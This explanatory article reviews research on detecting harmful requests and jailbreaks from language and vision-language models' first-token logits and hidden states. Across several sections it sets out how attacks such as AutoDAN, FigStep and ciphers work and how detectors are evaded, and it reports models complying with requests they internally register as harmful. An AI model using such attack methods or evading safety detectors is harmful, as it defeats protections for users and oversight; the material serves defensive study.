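When asked the deceptive questions without a hint, LLaVA-1.5-7B accepted the false premise in 80.00% of them. The probe missed 7.22% of them, with an accuracy of 92.44% and an AUC of 0.972. For the hint, the researchers used a long instruction from MAD-Bench to compare each detail of the question with the image, and LLaVA's failure rate fell to 37.33%. When Qian and colleagues tried this instruction on a later model, LLaVA-NeXT-13B, overall accuracy rose from 49.65% to 68.21%, but accuracy on the small group of questions with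 a wrong number fell from 68.75% to 45.16%.

The direct version of this test asked the model to reply "No" if the question was inconsistent with the image. LLaVA-1.5-7B failed to do so for 81.56% of the deceptive questions. The probability of "No" as the first word was usually higher for a deceptive question than for an ordinary one (AUC 0.913), but it was seldom high enough for the model to choose "No". A lower threshold on this probability would have corrected many of the errors without a trained classifier.

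The probability rose for the word that the instruction had assigned to inconsistent questions, even though nobody had fitted weights to the labels. This is better evidence that the model registers the inconsistency than a high probe score would be. The equivalent readout for harmful requests had an AUC of 0.440, so the evidence that LLaVA registers harm depends on the trained probe.

### Fine-tuning and other ways to find the signal

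Zhao and colleagues also used the labelled examples to train LLaVA-1.5-7B itself, in two ways. In one, they fine-tuned the finished model for five passes over the examples. In the other, they added the examples to LLaVA's own image-training data and repeated that stage of its training. Both used LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

The examples came from six tasks. Three were the tests on unsafe, unanswerable and deceptive questions. The other three were predicting whether the model's answer to a maths problem was correct, saying whether a given object was in a picture, and sorting pictures into categories. Both kinds of training improved LLaVA on every task, but the probes generally did better, except on the maths problems. The probes also trained faster and had far fewer weights to adjust. And because a probe is separate from the model,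 training it avoids the damage that fine-tuning can do to the model's other abilities.

The comparison favours the probes in one respect, because each probe learned a single task while the fine-tuned model had to learn all six together and give its answers in words. The researchers combined the tasks because some had so few examples that the model would probably have memorised them. Their result shows that a probe uses a small set of labels more efficiently, but it does not show how well a fine-tuned model would do with thousands of examples of unsafe requests.

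On the object task, the probe's advantage was smaller and depended on the amount of training data. When the objects were chosen at random, LLaVA's accuracy was 87.03%, and a probe trained on 1,000 pictures reached 90.20%. On a harder version, designed to make the model report objects that are not there, a probe trained on 100 pictures reached 82.77%, slightly below LLaVA's 83.67%.

The study also used the direct question about harm to compare logit probes with three earlier methods of finding hidden information in language models. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the logit probe had an AUC of 0.967. Inference-time intervention, which trains probes on labelled examples at many points inside the model, was almost as high at 0.965. The label-free method of Burns and colleagues had an AUC of 0.733, and representation engineering, which looks for directions in the hidden states that correspond to a concept, had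 0.583.

Training with labels therefore seems to matter more than the choice of logits. A trained probe can use any difference that happens to match the labels, but a method without labels can only find differences that are already prominent in the model.

### Replacing the first word with a refusal

Zhao and colleagues propose a simple way to use the probe's result in time to change the answer. The model processes the request and computes the first-token logits, which the probe classifies. If the probe labels the request safe, the model continues as usual. If not, the system replaces the first token with the opening of a refusal, and the model writes the rest. For unsafe requests, this opening says that answering would generate harmful content and ends with "because".

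The published examples show that the inserted opening does not determine the rest of the response. In one, the image named an activity, cyber espionage, and the prompt requested steps for carrying it out. After the inserted refusal, InstructBLIP wrote that it would not give detailed steps because sharing them would be illegal and unethical, but then offered general tips, such as using several layers of encryption.

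In another example, the question was about the colour of green teddy bears on a sled. The probe flagged it as deceptive, and MiniGPT4 completed the template by claiming that it had received no image. LLaVA did somewhat better with a photograph of an envelope and a question about who it was for and where it came from. It speculated at length about both, but finished by saying that the image did not show the sender's exact location.

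The espionage case differs from the result of Qi and colleagues, whose text-only model rarely complied after an inserted refusal. A few published examples cannot show how often a vision-language model would return to the request after the template. This method may make such a return more likely, since the word "because" prompts the model to discuss the request further and the model had been about to comply.

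A fixed refusal with nothing after it would remove the problem, and the researchers do return a fixed answer in tasks that need only a word or two. The open-ended template has the advantage of giving the user a reason. But the model generates that reason to fit an opening it was given, so even a convincing reason is not evidence that the model understood why the request was unsafe. In the teddy bear example, the explanation is far from the real problem with the question.

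The probe's mistakes also affect any version of the method. On the test set for LLaVA-1.5-7B, replies to about one in eight safe requests would have begun by calling the request harmful.

### Limitations that the study acknowledges

Zhao and colleagues name three limitations, one of which is that all their experiments used linear classifiers. They suggest that there may be another way to measure how much information the logits carry about whether a request is a jailbreak or a question is unanswerable. A linear probe gives only a lower limit on that information, since it misses any pattern that a weighted sum cannot express.

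The method also needs labelled examples, and the study leaves an approach without labels to future work. Anyone applying the probe must therefore decide beforehand what counts as unsafe and collect examples of it.

Their third limitation concerns the test data. Simple classifiers trained on the output of CLIP, the source of LLaVA's image encoder, performed almost as well as the logit probe without using LLaVA's language model, and some of them saw only the text or only the image. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the field needs datasets on which a classifier given only the text or only the image would score close to chance. They propose asking two similar questions about the same picture, one answerable and one not, so that a classifier would have to relate the question to the picture to tell them apart.

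## Recognising harm, preparing to refuse and being unsure

The labels in the 2024 study recorded only whether a request was unsafe, so a probe trained on them could have learned to detect harm in the request, a coming refusal, or the lack of a clearly most likely first word. These usually occur together, because a safety-trained model refuses most openly harmful requests and may have no clearly most likely first word for the rest. To find out which one the probe detects, researchers need requests where the three do not occur together.

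### Four cases

A harm signal is higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones, whether or not the model refuses them. A refusal signal rises with the model's tendency to refuse, whatever the reason. An uncertainty signal rises when no opening word is clearly more probable than the others. Each signal should produce a different pattern across the four combinations of harmful or harmless request and refusal or compliance.

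| Request | Reply | Harm signal | Refusal signal | Uncertainty signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refused | High | High | Low if the refusal is firm |
| Harmful | Answered | High | Low | High if the model nearly refused |
| Harmless | Refused | Low | High | High if the model nearly answered |
| Harmless | Answered | Low | Low | Low if one opening word is the obvious choice |

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, use the same four groups, with 50 prompts from each in their test set. They also show that a refusal signal need not indicate danger, because models also decline requests that are incomplete, that need abilities they lack, or that assume they have a body. When they removed the component of the hidden states associated with safety refusals, safety refusals largely disappeared, but the models still declined about 30% to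 50% of these other requests. A vision-language model could similarly decline a question because the photograph is too blurred.

A harm signal and a refusal signal give the same prediction for harmful requests that the model refuses and harmless requests that it answers, so these cases can't be used to tell the two signals apart. Harmful requests that the model answers are more useful, but it may still have a weak tendency to refuse them. In the first section's four-token example, "Sorry" had a probability of 24% even though the answer began with "The".

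A stricter test compares answered harmful requests with refused harmless ones. A harm signal should rank the answered harmful requests higher, giving an AUC near 1, while a refusal signal should rank them lower, giving an AUC near 0.

Figures from the 2024 study allow a rough version of this test. With the hint in the prompt, LLaVA-1.5-7B declined about 740 of the 1,710 safe requests, while the probe flagged about 255 of the 1,710 as unsafe. Even if LLaVA declined all 255, the probe must have labelled at least 480 of the declined requests safe, or about two-thirds. So the probe was not simply predicting LLaVA's replies, but it may not have been detecting harm either, since it could have used anything else that matched the labels.

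### The opening word gives a refusal away

*SDialog* (Burdisso, Baroudi and colleagues, 2025) describes a toolkit for building and studying dialogue systems. As a demonstration, the researchers gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a text-only model, harmful requests from several public collections and harmless instructions from another. They then averaged the probability of each possible first token over each group.

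On harmful requests, the token "I" had an average first-token probability of 0.95. The model's usual refusals begin "I'm sorry, but I can't" or "I cannot assist". On harmless requests, the highest average was 0.26, for "Here". A probe could therefore separate the two groups almost perfectly with a single logit, but it would detect only that the model was about to refuse.

The average of 0.26 does not mean the model was unsure how to answer harmless requests. If it began a quarter of its answers with "Here" and the rest with various other words, and was certain of its choice each time, the average for "Here" would still be about 0.25. Measuring uncertainty requires the top token's probability for each request.

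"I" can also begin a perfectly helpful answer, and the words that make a refusal unmistakable come later. In ten refusals that *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) displays, "sorry" is the third token, and the start of "cannot", "can't" or "don't" is the seventh. Researchers can allow for this by scoring several opening words at once. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) uses five refusal words (I, Sorry, Unfortunately, Cannot, Can) and five compliance words (Sure, Of, Here, Let, Certainly), and subtracts the average log-probability of the second list from that of the first:

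m = (1/5) Σ log pᵢ (refusal words) − (1/5) Σ log pⱼ (compliance words)

This score is a linear probe with hand-picked weights of 1/5 for each refusal word, −1/5 for each compliance word and 0 for the rest of the vocabulary. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* calls the result a "lexical margin", which does not measure whether the completed answer is safe.

Refusal words can be a poor guide to harm because a detector that relies on them can also flag many harmless requests. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) tested a version of its detector that used only tokens from ten common refusal phrases, including "I apologize" and "As an AI". On Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, this version flagged 95.79% of harmful requests but also 38.86% of harmless ones. On Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the figures were 93.94% and 45.83%.

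The choice of tokens does not explain these false alarms, because Qwen3-8B has the same 22 refusal tokens as Qwen2-7B and refuses in a more consistent pattern. In the two weaker cases, the pattern overlaps more with the pattern for harmless requests. Even a readout made entirely of refusal words therefore has to be checked separately on each model.

### Harm and refusal at different positions

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for a harm signal in three text-only models: the chat version of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct. A different team conducted the 2024 study.

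Chat software places markers after a user's request to show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. The researchers compared the hidden states at the last token of the request and at the last marker. Information about the whole request is available at both. When they removed the markers, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 100% to 85.3% on Llama-2, from 96% to 58.9% on Llama-3 and from 98% to 81.3% on Qwen2. This suggested to them that the models form much of the refusal while processing the markers.

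For each layer and position, they averaged the hidden states of refused harmful requests and, separately, those of answered harmless ones. They then scored other requests by which average was closer:

s(h) = cos(h, μ_refused harmful) − cos(h, μ_answered harmless)

Here h is the hidden state of a new request, each μ is one of the averages, and cos is cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A positive score means the request is nearer to the refused harmful ones.

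The two remaining cases were harmful requests that the models answered and harmless ones that they refused. The refused harmless requests came from XSTest, a collection of innocent questions containing alarming words, such as how to "strangle options" to make money (a strangle is a trading strategy). At the last token of the request, the states grouped by harm. Answered harmful requests were on average closer to the refused harmful ones, and refused harmless requests were closer to the answered harmless ones. At the last marker, the states grouped by refusal instead, though in Llama-2 this happened only in the later layers.

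Part of the reversal between positions could come from differences in the requests used. The appendix indicates that the researchers selected answered harmful requests separately for each position, using the models' behaviour without the markers for the earlier one. With the markers, the models refused almost everything in two of the three collections of harmful requests, so most of the answered examples for the later position had to come from the third.

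Zhao, Huang and colleagues also turned the score at the last token of the request into a detector. They set the reference points using 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples, averaged the score over all layers, and labelled a request harmful if the average was positive. The detector's results on the two informative cases were as follows.

| Model | Answered harmful requests labelled harmful | Refused harmless requests labelled harmless |
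|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B chat | 93.9% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 59.3% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 54.6% | 91.6% |

A detector that only tracked refusals would be wrong on most of these requests. The percentages also give a minimum AUC for the stricter test, because every harmful request with a positive score ranks above every harmless one with a negative score. The minimum is 0.94 for Llama-2, 0.47 for Llama-3 and 0.50 for Qwen2, while a refusal signal would have an AUC near 0. But on the two newer models, the detector missed more than four in ten of the harmful requests they answered, so it is an overstatement to say that these models generally register the harm and answer anyway.

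### The steering test

Grouping shows only that hidden states differ, so the researchers also tested whether changing the states changed the replies. They used steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's hidden states while it runs. The harm direction was the average state for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones, measured at the last token of the request. They calculated the refusal direction the same way from refused and answered requests, but at the last marker. The refused requests were mostly harmful, so the two directions differed mainly in the token position where the states were measured.

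Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests. At the most effective layer, Llama-3 refused 94% of them with the harm direction and 100% with the refusal direction. On the other two models, the harm direction was much less effective than the refusal direction. In this experiment, though, a refusal is the expected reply whether the added direction represents harm or refusal.

In the next experiment, Zhao, Huang and colleagues followed each request with a question asking whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" for yes or "No" for no. For a request about how to kill the lights in a room, the right reply is "No". A vector that makes the request seem harmful should change the reply to "Certainly", while one that merely favours the language of refusal should leave it at "No".

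Adding the harm direction changed replies from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally did not. With harmful requests, subtracting the harm direction changed "Certainly" to "No", while subtracting the refusal direction did not. The paper illustrates this with Qwen2 and reports similar results on Llama-3 and with other wordings of the question.

The result for the harm direction is hard to explain as a preference for particular words. The same direction produced refusals when the request stood alone and "Certainly" when the question followed the request, and an increase in perceived harm would have both effects.

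The result for the refusal direction is weaker evidence. "No" is a refusal word, so a strong push towards refusal could produce it even if the request seemed more harmful. The researchers also had to add the refusal direction to the whole input, including the question and the markers, because adding it to the request alone had almost no effect, whereas they added the harm direction only to the tokens before the question.

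Harm may not be a single signal either. Zhao, Huang and colleagues calculated a separate harm direction in Qwen2 for each category of harmful request. For requests involving hate, harassment and violence, subtracting that category's direction changed the reply to "No" every time, while subtracting the direction for political campaigning did so 32% of the time. MM-SafetyBench combines hate speech with political lobbying and financial advice, so a probe trained on all of it may have to combine several signals under one label.

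### Does the last position still carry information about harm?

A model computes its first-token logits at the last marker, where the hidden states grouped by refusal. The logits might therefore contain a refusal signal, but this grouping does not rule out a harm signal as well. The method shows only which difference most influences cosine similarity, and a smaller difference can be present without affecting the result.

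Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers. The first is 5 if the model will refuse and −5 if it will answer, and the second is 1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one.

| Case | Hidden state | Score s |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | (5, 1) | 2.00 |
| Harmful, answered | (−5, 1) | −1.85 |
| Harmless, refused | (5, −1) | 1.85 |
| Harmless, answered | (−5, −1) | −2.00 |

The score groups the requests entirely by refusal, but a linear probe with weights of 0 and 1 detects harm from the same states without error. A probe on the logits could do the same if the output layer preserves both numbers.

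Measurements on a multilingual model suggest that such an imbalance can occur. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), the gap between harmful and harmless requests was widest at layer 9, where the averages were 0.95 standard deviations apart. That would correspond to an AUC of about 0.75 if the values were normally distributed with equal spread. The change in the hidden state that accompanied refusal grew from a length of 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18 and was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction throughout. A large refusal component in the late layers could easily dominate a comparison by cosine similarity, though a harm signal this weak would also be hard for a probe to use.

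The harm signal can be much stronger in other models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found averages 5.01 standard deviations apart in GPT-OSS, a reasoning model, at the last token of the request. The direction separating them had a cosine similarity of only 0.16 with the later refusal direction. The study also found that refusal depended specifically on harm in two of four models, although only one of those results came from an intervention. In a third model, refusal depended on moral content more broadly, and the result for the fourth was unclear.

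Zhao, Huang and colleagues do not claim that harm and refusal are completely separate. They write that the last marker "mainly" encodes refusal, that zero may not be the right threshold for their score, and that harm and refusal "could be interleaved". They also cite two 2025 studies, *AdaSteer* and *SafeSwitch*, which found that deeper layers can distinguish the harmful requests a model answers from the safe ones it answers.

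Their steering test is another reason to expect some information about harm in the logits. Changing the harm direction earlier in the prompt changed the model's choice between "Certainly" and "No", which depends on the logits at the end of the prompt. The information therefore reaches the output when the prompt asks about harm. It could also reach the output for a plain request, but there it usually appears as a refusal, so it is hard to distinguish from a refusal signal.

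A more direct test would be to train a harm probe on the states at the last marker and score it only on harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it refused. The test would also need a vision-language model, since Zhao, Huang and colleagues tested only text models with seven or eight billion parameters.

The answer would affect how developers repair a model that complies with disguised requests. If the harm signal is intact, they need to change how the model uses it. If the disguise has degraded the signal, the model needs more or better safety data. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) makes this distinction for requests written in code and notes that refusal rates cannot show which case applies. The paper also tried a probe, but withdrew that attempt because the probe was not reliable enough.

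### Confidence in the first word

Measuring uncertainty doesn't require a list of refusal words. In *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025) use the probability of the most likely first token, which they call the model's confidence. They expected confidence to be lower on jailbreaks, which either give instructions that conflict with the model's safety training or use a format that the training did not cover, such as a cipher.

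Free Jailbreak Detection places a short instruction, such as "You are a good Assistant", before every prompt. It then flags the prompt as a jailbreak if the largest first-token probability, calculated at a chosen temperature, is below a threshold. This requires no extra run of the model, so it adds almost no computing time. In one timing test, ordinary processing took 394 seconds, Free Jailbreak Detection took 396, and a detector that checks several altered copies of each prompt took 1,568.

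Temperature never changes which token is most likely for a given prompt, but it can change which of two prompts has the higher confidence. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two prompts and a three-token vocabulary.

| Prompt | Logits | Confidence at temperature 1 | Confidence at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 9, 1 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| B | 10, 8, 8 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

The reordering follows from the softmax formula. If gᵢ is the gap between the top logit and the logit of another token i, then

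confidence = 1 / (1 + Σᵢ exp(−gᵢ / t))

Prompt A has one close rival, with a gap of 1, and one that hardly matters. Prompt B has two rivals, each with a gap of 2. At a temperature of 1, the sum is 0.37 for A and 0.27 for B, so B has the higher confidence. At a temperature of 2, the sum is 0.62 for A and 0.74 for B, so A has the higher confidence. Raising the temperature increases a distant rival's contribution by a larger factor than a close one's, and the order changes at a temperature of about 1.45.

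Chen and colleagues argue that jailbreaks tend to resemble prompt B, with the remaining probability spread more evenly over the other tokens. In the one real case they print, from Llama-2-7B, the jailbreak had slightly higher confidence than the harmless prompt at a temperature of 1 (0.9999807 against 0.9999777) but slightly lower confidence at 1.25 (0.9998046 against 0.9998197). The model was almost certain of its first word for both prompts at both temperatures, so the detector was relying on tiny differences in confidence.

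The researchers used labelled prompts to choose a temperature for each model, so the method involves some training. It still has far less freedom to fit the data than a probe with 32,000 weights.

### Why confidence can point the wrong way

Chen and colleagues also tested first-token confidence without the added instruction. One of their attacks was AutoDAN, which repeatedly alters a readable prompt until a safety-trained model complies. The researchers expected confidence to be lower on the jailbreaks, and an AUC above 0.5 means that it usually was.

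| Model | AUC, confidence alone | AUC, with the added instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B chat | 0.887 | 0.958 |
| Llama-2-13B chat | 0.890 | 0.921 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.171 | 0.796 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.047 | 0.937 |
| Guanaco-7B | 0.708 | 0.895 |
| Guanaco-13B | 0.771 | 0.747 |

Both columns include the tuned temperature, which had little effect on the contrast between Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B. Without it, the AUCs for confidence alone were 0.874 for Llama-2-7B and 0.162 for Vicuna-7B.

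An AUC of 0.171 still shows a difference, because Vicuna-7B was more confident on the jailbreak than on the harmless prompt in 83% of pairs. A detector that flagged high confidence would have an AUC of 0.829 on Vicuna-7B but only 0.113 on Llama-2-7B.

AutoDAN's method explains the high confidence on Vicuna. The attack searches for prompts that make a chosen harmful reply, including its opening words, as likely as possible. The example that Chen and colleagues print even includes an instruction to begin with "Sure, here is how to". If the attack succeeds completely, the model's confidence in its first word should be very high because the prompt specifies that word, whereas a harmless question leaves more ways to begin.

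It is less clear why Llama-2 was less confident on the same kind of attack. Chen and colleagues suggest that a safety-trained model may still give refusal words some probability after a jailbreak has worked, which would lower its confidence in any other opening. They also suggest that jailbreaks disrupt the model's predictions because they are unlike its training text. Low confidence could therefore reflect a remaining tendency to refuse or unfamiliar text, and neither explanation requires the model to detect harm.

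The direction of the signal also depends on the attack. On jailbreaks that use a cipher, confidence alone gave an AUC of 0.797 for Vicuna-7B, which was usually less confident on the jailbreak, and 0.303 for Vicuna-13B, which was usually more confident. Someone using confidence as a detector would need to know both the model and the type of attack to tell whether high or low confidence was the warning sign.

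With the added instruction, the effect ran in the expected direction on Vicuna. According to Chen and colleagues, the instruction raises confidence on harmless prompts but has less effect on jailbreaks, which take up most of the model's attention. In support of this, their analysis of Vicuna-7B found that the instruction contributed more to the first token when the prompt was harmless. The improved score therefore depends partly on how strongly a prompt competes with an unrelated instruction, whereas the original idea was to measure hesitation. An attacker who knows the method can also optimise against it, which reduced the AUC on Vicuna-7B to 0.476.

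A small test on the Mistral version of LLaVA-1.6, a vision-language model, gave mixed results. The harmless examples came from two collections of ordinary questions about images. The attacks came from MM-SafetyBench and from FigStep, which puts the harmful request into the image as text.

| Attack | AUC, confidence alone | AUC, with the added instruction |
|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 0.850 | 0.926 |
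| MM-SafetyBench, generated picture | 0.665 | 0.709 |
| MM-SafetyBench, typed phrase | 0.597 | 0.740 |
| MM-SafetyBench, picture and typed phrase | 0.575 | 0.605 |

Chen and colleagues think the instruction helped less here because an image adds so many tokens to the input that a short sentence has little influence. On the combined pictures and phrases, confidence alone was only slightly better than guessing, whereas the trained probe in the 2024 study had an AUC of 0.970 on requests from the same benchmark. The probe probably used much more than the model's confidence, although the two studies used different versions of LLaVA and different harmless questions. The harmless questions in the LLaVA-1.6 test had a different format from the attacks, so even its modest AUCs may partly reflect that difference.

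## Why a model may answer a request it registers as unsafe

In the 2024 study, the probe on LLaVA-1.5-7B's first-token logits flagged at least 90% of the attacks that the model answered. If the probe was detecting danger, the model had that information but still didn't refuse. The information may emerge too deep in the model's layers to affect the reply, or it may emerge in time but have too little influence on the choice of words. The model could also lose the information during generation, as its own answer begins to influence it more than the request does. To distinguish these explanations, researchers have tracked the signal across layers and tokens.

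### Reading a middle layer in words

The output layer normally receives only the last layer's hidden state. States from earlier layers have the same length, so researchers can pass them through the output layer too and see which words they favour. This technique is the logit lens. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, write the calculation as

z⁽ᵏ⁾ = Wh⁽ᵏ⁾

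Here h⁽ᵏ⁾ is the hidden state after layer k, W is the output layer's matrix, and z⁽ᵏ⁾ is the resulting list of logits. The calculation skips all the layers after k. In the four-token model from the second section, suppose an unsafe request produces the state (0.5, 2) at a middle layer and (2, 1) at the last layer.

| Token | Row of W | Logit, middle layer | Logit, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | (3, 0) | 1.5 | 6 |
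| Sure | (2, 0) | 1 | 4 |
| I | (1, 1) | 2.5 | 3 |
| Sorry | (0, 2) | 4 | 2 |

At the middle layer, "Sorry" is more probable than "The", but by the last layer "The" is more probable and the model answers. The final logits alone would not show that a refusal word was more probable at an earlier layer.

The lens is less reliable in the early layers, which may hold information that later layers have yet to turn into words. In *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) took the five most likely tokens at each layer of three vision-language models and counted how many were readable words. The share fluctuated at first, then began to rise consistently after layer 15 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-v2 and after layer 18 in Qwen-VL. Layers before that point may still contain information about danger even if the lens finds no refusal words there.

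Nikolenko and colleagues used the lens to measure uncertainty, which does not require a list of words. At each token of a prompt, they calculated the entropy of the lens's probabilities, which is high when the probability is spread over many words. They then measured whether entropy tended to rise or fall over the prompt. In three text-only models, this trend separated harmful prompts from harmless ones best at intermediate layers and less well at the last layer. The average entropy of a prompt separated them much less well than the trend did.

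Two of the three models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-7B, were base versions without safety training, so the signal in them can hardly be the beginning of a trained refusal. It could come from differences in how people write harmful and harmless prompts. Separation was worse when the two were similar in style. Entropy fell over the course of harmful prompts in Llama and Qwen3-8B but rose in Gemma.

### Refusal words that appear late

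Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, used the logit lens to look for refusal words in vision-language models before the models write anything. They started a list of these words with the most frequent refusal tokens in replies to harmful requests with pictures. They then applied the lens to every layer at the last token of the prompt and added any of the five highest-scoring tokens that seemed related to refusal. They repeated this until few new tokens appeared.

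The published list has 20 entries. Some, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", are typical of refusals, but at least seven describe danger or crime, including "deadly", "illegal" and "conspiracy". The list omits "cannot" and "unable", although the paper gives both as examples of tokens for the initial set. A layer can therefore score high because it favours words about crime, even if it shows no tendency to refuse. Jiang and colleagues' "refusal signal" mixes the harm and refusal signals that the previous section separated.

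Their score for layer k is the cosine similarity between the layer's logits and a list r, which has a 1 for each of the chosen tokens and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary:

Fₖ = (z⁽ᵏ⁾ · r) / (‖z⁽ᵏ⁾‖ ‖r‖)

The numerator is the sum of the chosen tokens' logits. The denominator is the overall size of the logits, so a layer does not score high just because all its logits are large. If "Sorry" were the only chosen token in the four-token example, the middle layer would score 0.79 and the last layer 0.25.

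To choose which layers to use, the researchers subtracted the average Fₖ for six safe prompts from the average for six unsafe ones at each layer. They kept the range from the first to the last layer where this difference exceeded its value at the model's final layer. In the Vicuna version of LLaVA-1.6-7B, the range was layers 16 to 29. HiddenDetect flags a prompt if the area under the curve of Fₖ across the chosen layers exceeds a threshold.

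Jiang and colleagues call the method training-free, and it does not fit any weights. But it uses the 12 labelled prompts to choose layers, and several of those prompts have the same format as the test data. Two of the unsafe prompts, for example, use MM-SafetyBench's wording about a phrase at the bottom of the image.

The signal in the layer-by-layer scores was strong when a request stated its harmful aim directly, even with a matching generated picture. Jailbreaks that expressed the aim indirectly produced a weaker signal that peaked in a later layer, and the peak was later still when the jailbreak included a generated picture. Attacks with later peaks also succeeded more often.

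Jiang and colleagues attribute the delay to the extra work of combining a picture with text. But direct requests with pictures kept a strong signal in their comparison, which suggests that a picture alone doesn't cause the delay. The model may need more layers to work out what an indirect request means, whatever makes it indirect. The late peak is only correlated with attack success, so it may result from an effective disguise rather than cause the model to comply.

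A model may also be set to refuse before it forms the words, so a late peak in refusal words does not necessarily mean late recognition. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* applied the logit lens to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a text-only model with 28 layers, and found that "Sorry" first became the top word at layer 22 or 23, about four-fifths of the way through. Of the model's 91 refusals of harmful requests, 87 began "I'm sorry, but I". Yet a classifier trained on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt could already predict whether the model would refuse, with an AUC between 0.992 and 0.996 across seven models. A search for refusal words could miss that information until the later layers express it.

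### How well the refusal words detect attacks

HiddenDetect's AUC on three vision-language models was as follows.

| Test | LLaVA-1.6-7B | CogVLM | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest (text) | 0.868 | 0.834 | 0.762 |
| FigStep requests written as text | 0.976 | 0.962 | 0.866 |
| FigStep requests typed into an image | 0.846 | 0.823 | 0.764 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 0.997 | 0.991 | 0.910 |

The average over the four tests was 0.922 for LLaVA, 0.903 for CogVLM and 0.826 for Qwen-VL. GradSafe, the strongest of the other methods in the main comparison, averaged 0.798, 0.776 and 0.721.

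Moving FigStep's requests from text into an image lowered the AUC on all three models, which is consistent with a weaker refusal signal. But the harmless examples also changed. In the image tests, they came from MM-Vet, a general collection of questions about pictures, so they differed from the attacks in format as well as harmfulness. This may explain why MM-SafetyBench, which also puts much of the harmful content in images, gave the highest scores. Scores were considerably lower on XSTest, which is a harder test because its safe questions contain alarming words.

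The choice of layers mattered most for attacks typed into images. In a separate comparison on these attacks, the chosen range of layers gave an AUC of 0.830, all layers together gave 0.640, and the layers outside that range gave 0.502, which is no better than guessing. In a plot of LLaVA's hidden states, harmful and harmless requests were furthest apart at layers 22 to 24. By the last layer, many harmful requests had lower refusal scores than harmless ones.

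The refusal words therefore become a less reliable sign of danger just before the model answers. The full set of logits may still contain the information, and a trained probe can use all of them, while HiddenDetect uses only 20.

Jiang and colleagues also tested the chosen layers by multiplying the weights of layers 16 to 29 by 1.1 or 1.2. They then gave LLaVA harmless questions containing alarming words, each paired with a harmless image. Refusals rose from 33 to 47 with the smaller multiplier and 49 with the larger. This suggests that the layers contribute to refusals, but the extra refusals were mistakes because the questions were harmless. The experiment does not show that the layers respond to danger itself, and it would be more convincing if they had also made the same change to the early layers.

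### Removing the heads that support refusal

Wang and colleagues argue that vision-language models judge safety in earlier layers than those where they understand the request. The researchers looked for the parts of a model that drive its refusals, focusing on attention heads. Each layer has many heads, which carry information from earlier positions in the sequence to later ones.

To rank the heads, the researchers ran each model on 100 MM-SafetyBench requests that it had refused and found the main direction in which its last-layer activations varied. They then disabled one head at a time, found the main direction again, and used the angle between the two directions to measure that head's importance. They repeated the procedure with 100 ordinary questions about pictures and discarded any head that was also among the most important for these questions. Most of the top ten remaining heads were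 in the earlier layers.

Disabling the five most important heads made the models comply with many requests they had previously refused. On these requests, the attack success rate rose by 59 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5-7B and by 67 for MiniGPT-v2. Wang and colleagues report an average rise of 47 points, so if that covers all three models, Qwen-VL's rate rose by only about 15.

This is causal evidence, because the researchers changed the model and its behaviour changed. However, it applies only to requests that the model had refused, and in the main test LLaVA complied with 97.86% of the attacks from MM-SafetyBench. The heads may be necessary for the roughly 2% of attacks that it refused, but disabling them cannot show why it complied with the rest. Wang and colleagues also counted refusals by searching for keywords, so a model that merely stopped using its standard phrases would look less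 safe. A comparison with five other heads from the same layers would help rule out general damage to the model.

### Separation in the middle layers

The evidence that understanding comes later is mainly from plots. Wang and colleagues plotted the hidden states at the last token of harmful and harmless prompts with t-SNE, which places vectors in two dimensions so that similar ones tend to be close together. In MiniGPT-v2, the two kinds of prompt were mixed in the early layers, formed separate clusters around layer 15 and mixed again in the deeper layers.

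Wang and colleagues conclude that the model can tell safe from unsafe requests in its middle layers but does not fully carry this ability through to its output. They suggest that the later layers focus on producing language, since readable words become more common there. The model's internal states for a text and a picture with the same meaning also become more similar in deeper layers.

But t-SNE does not preserve all the differences between vectors, so two groups that overlap on the plot may still be easy to separate. In the same study, a linear probe on the output logits correctly labelled at least 97% of MM-SafetyBench's attacks on all three models, so the information must still have been present in the output, even though the plots suggest it had faded. The harmful and harmless prompts also came from different datasets, so the clusters in the middle layers may partly reflect differences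 in format.

Zhao and colleagues' results fit this interpretation. They trained probes on each layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, using the hidden states one position after the prompt. Probes on the earliest layers could not predict whether a question was answerable. After about ten layers, the probes did about as well as those on the first-token logits, and probes on the last few layers did only slightly worse. This small decline is very different from the mixing that the t-SNE plots seem to show.

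The order of the layers is also less clear than the argument requires. In LLaVA and MiniGPT-v2, the safety-critical layer closest to the point of clear separation was layer 13, two layers before that point. In Qwen-VL, it was layer 17, one layer before. Most of the important heads come earlier, but at least some are in layers where the model has nearly finished separating the two kinds of prompt.

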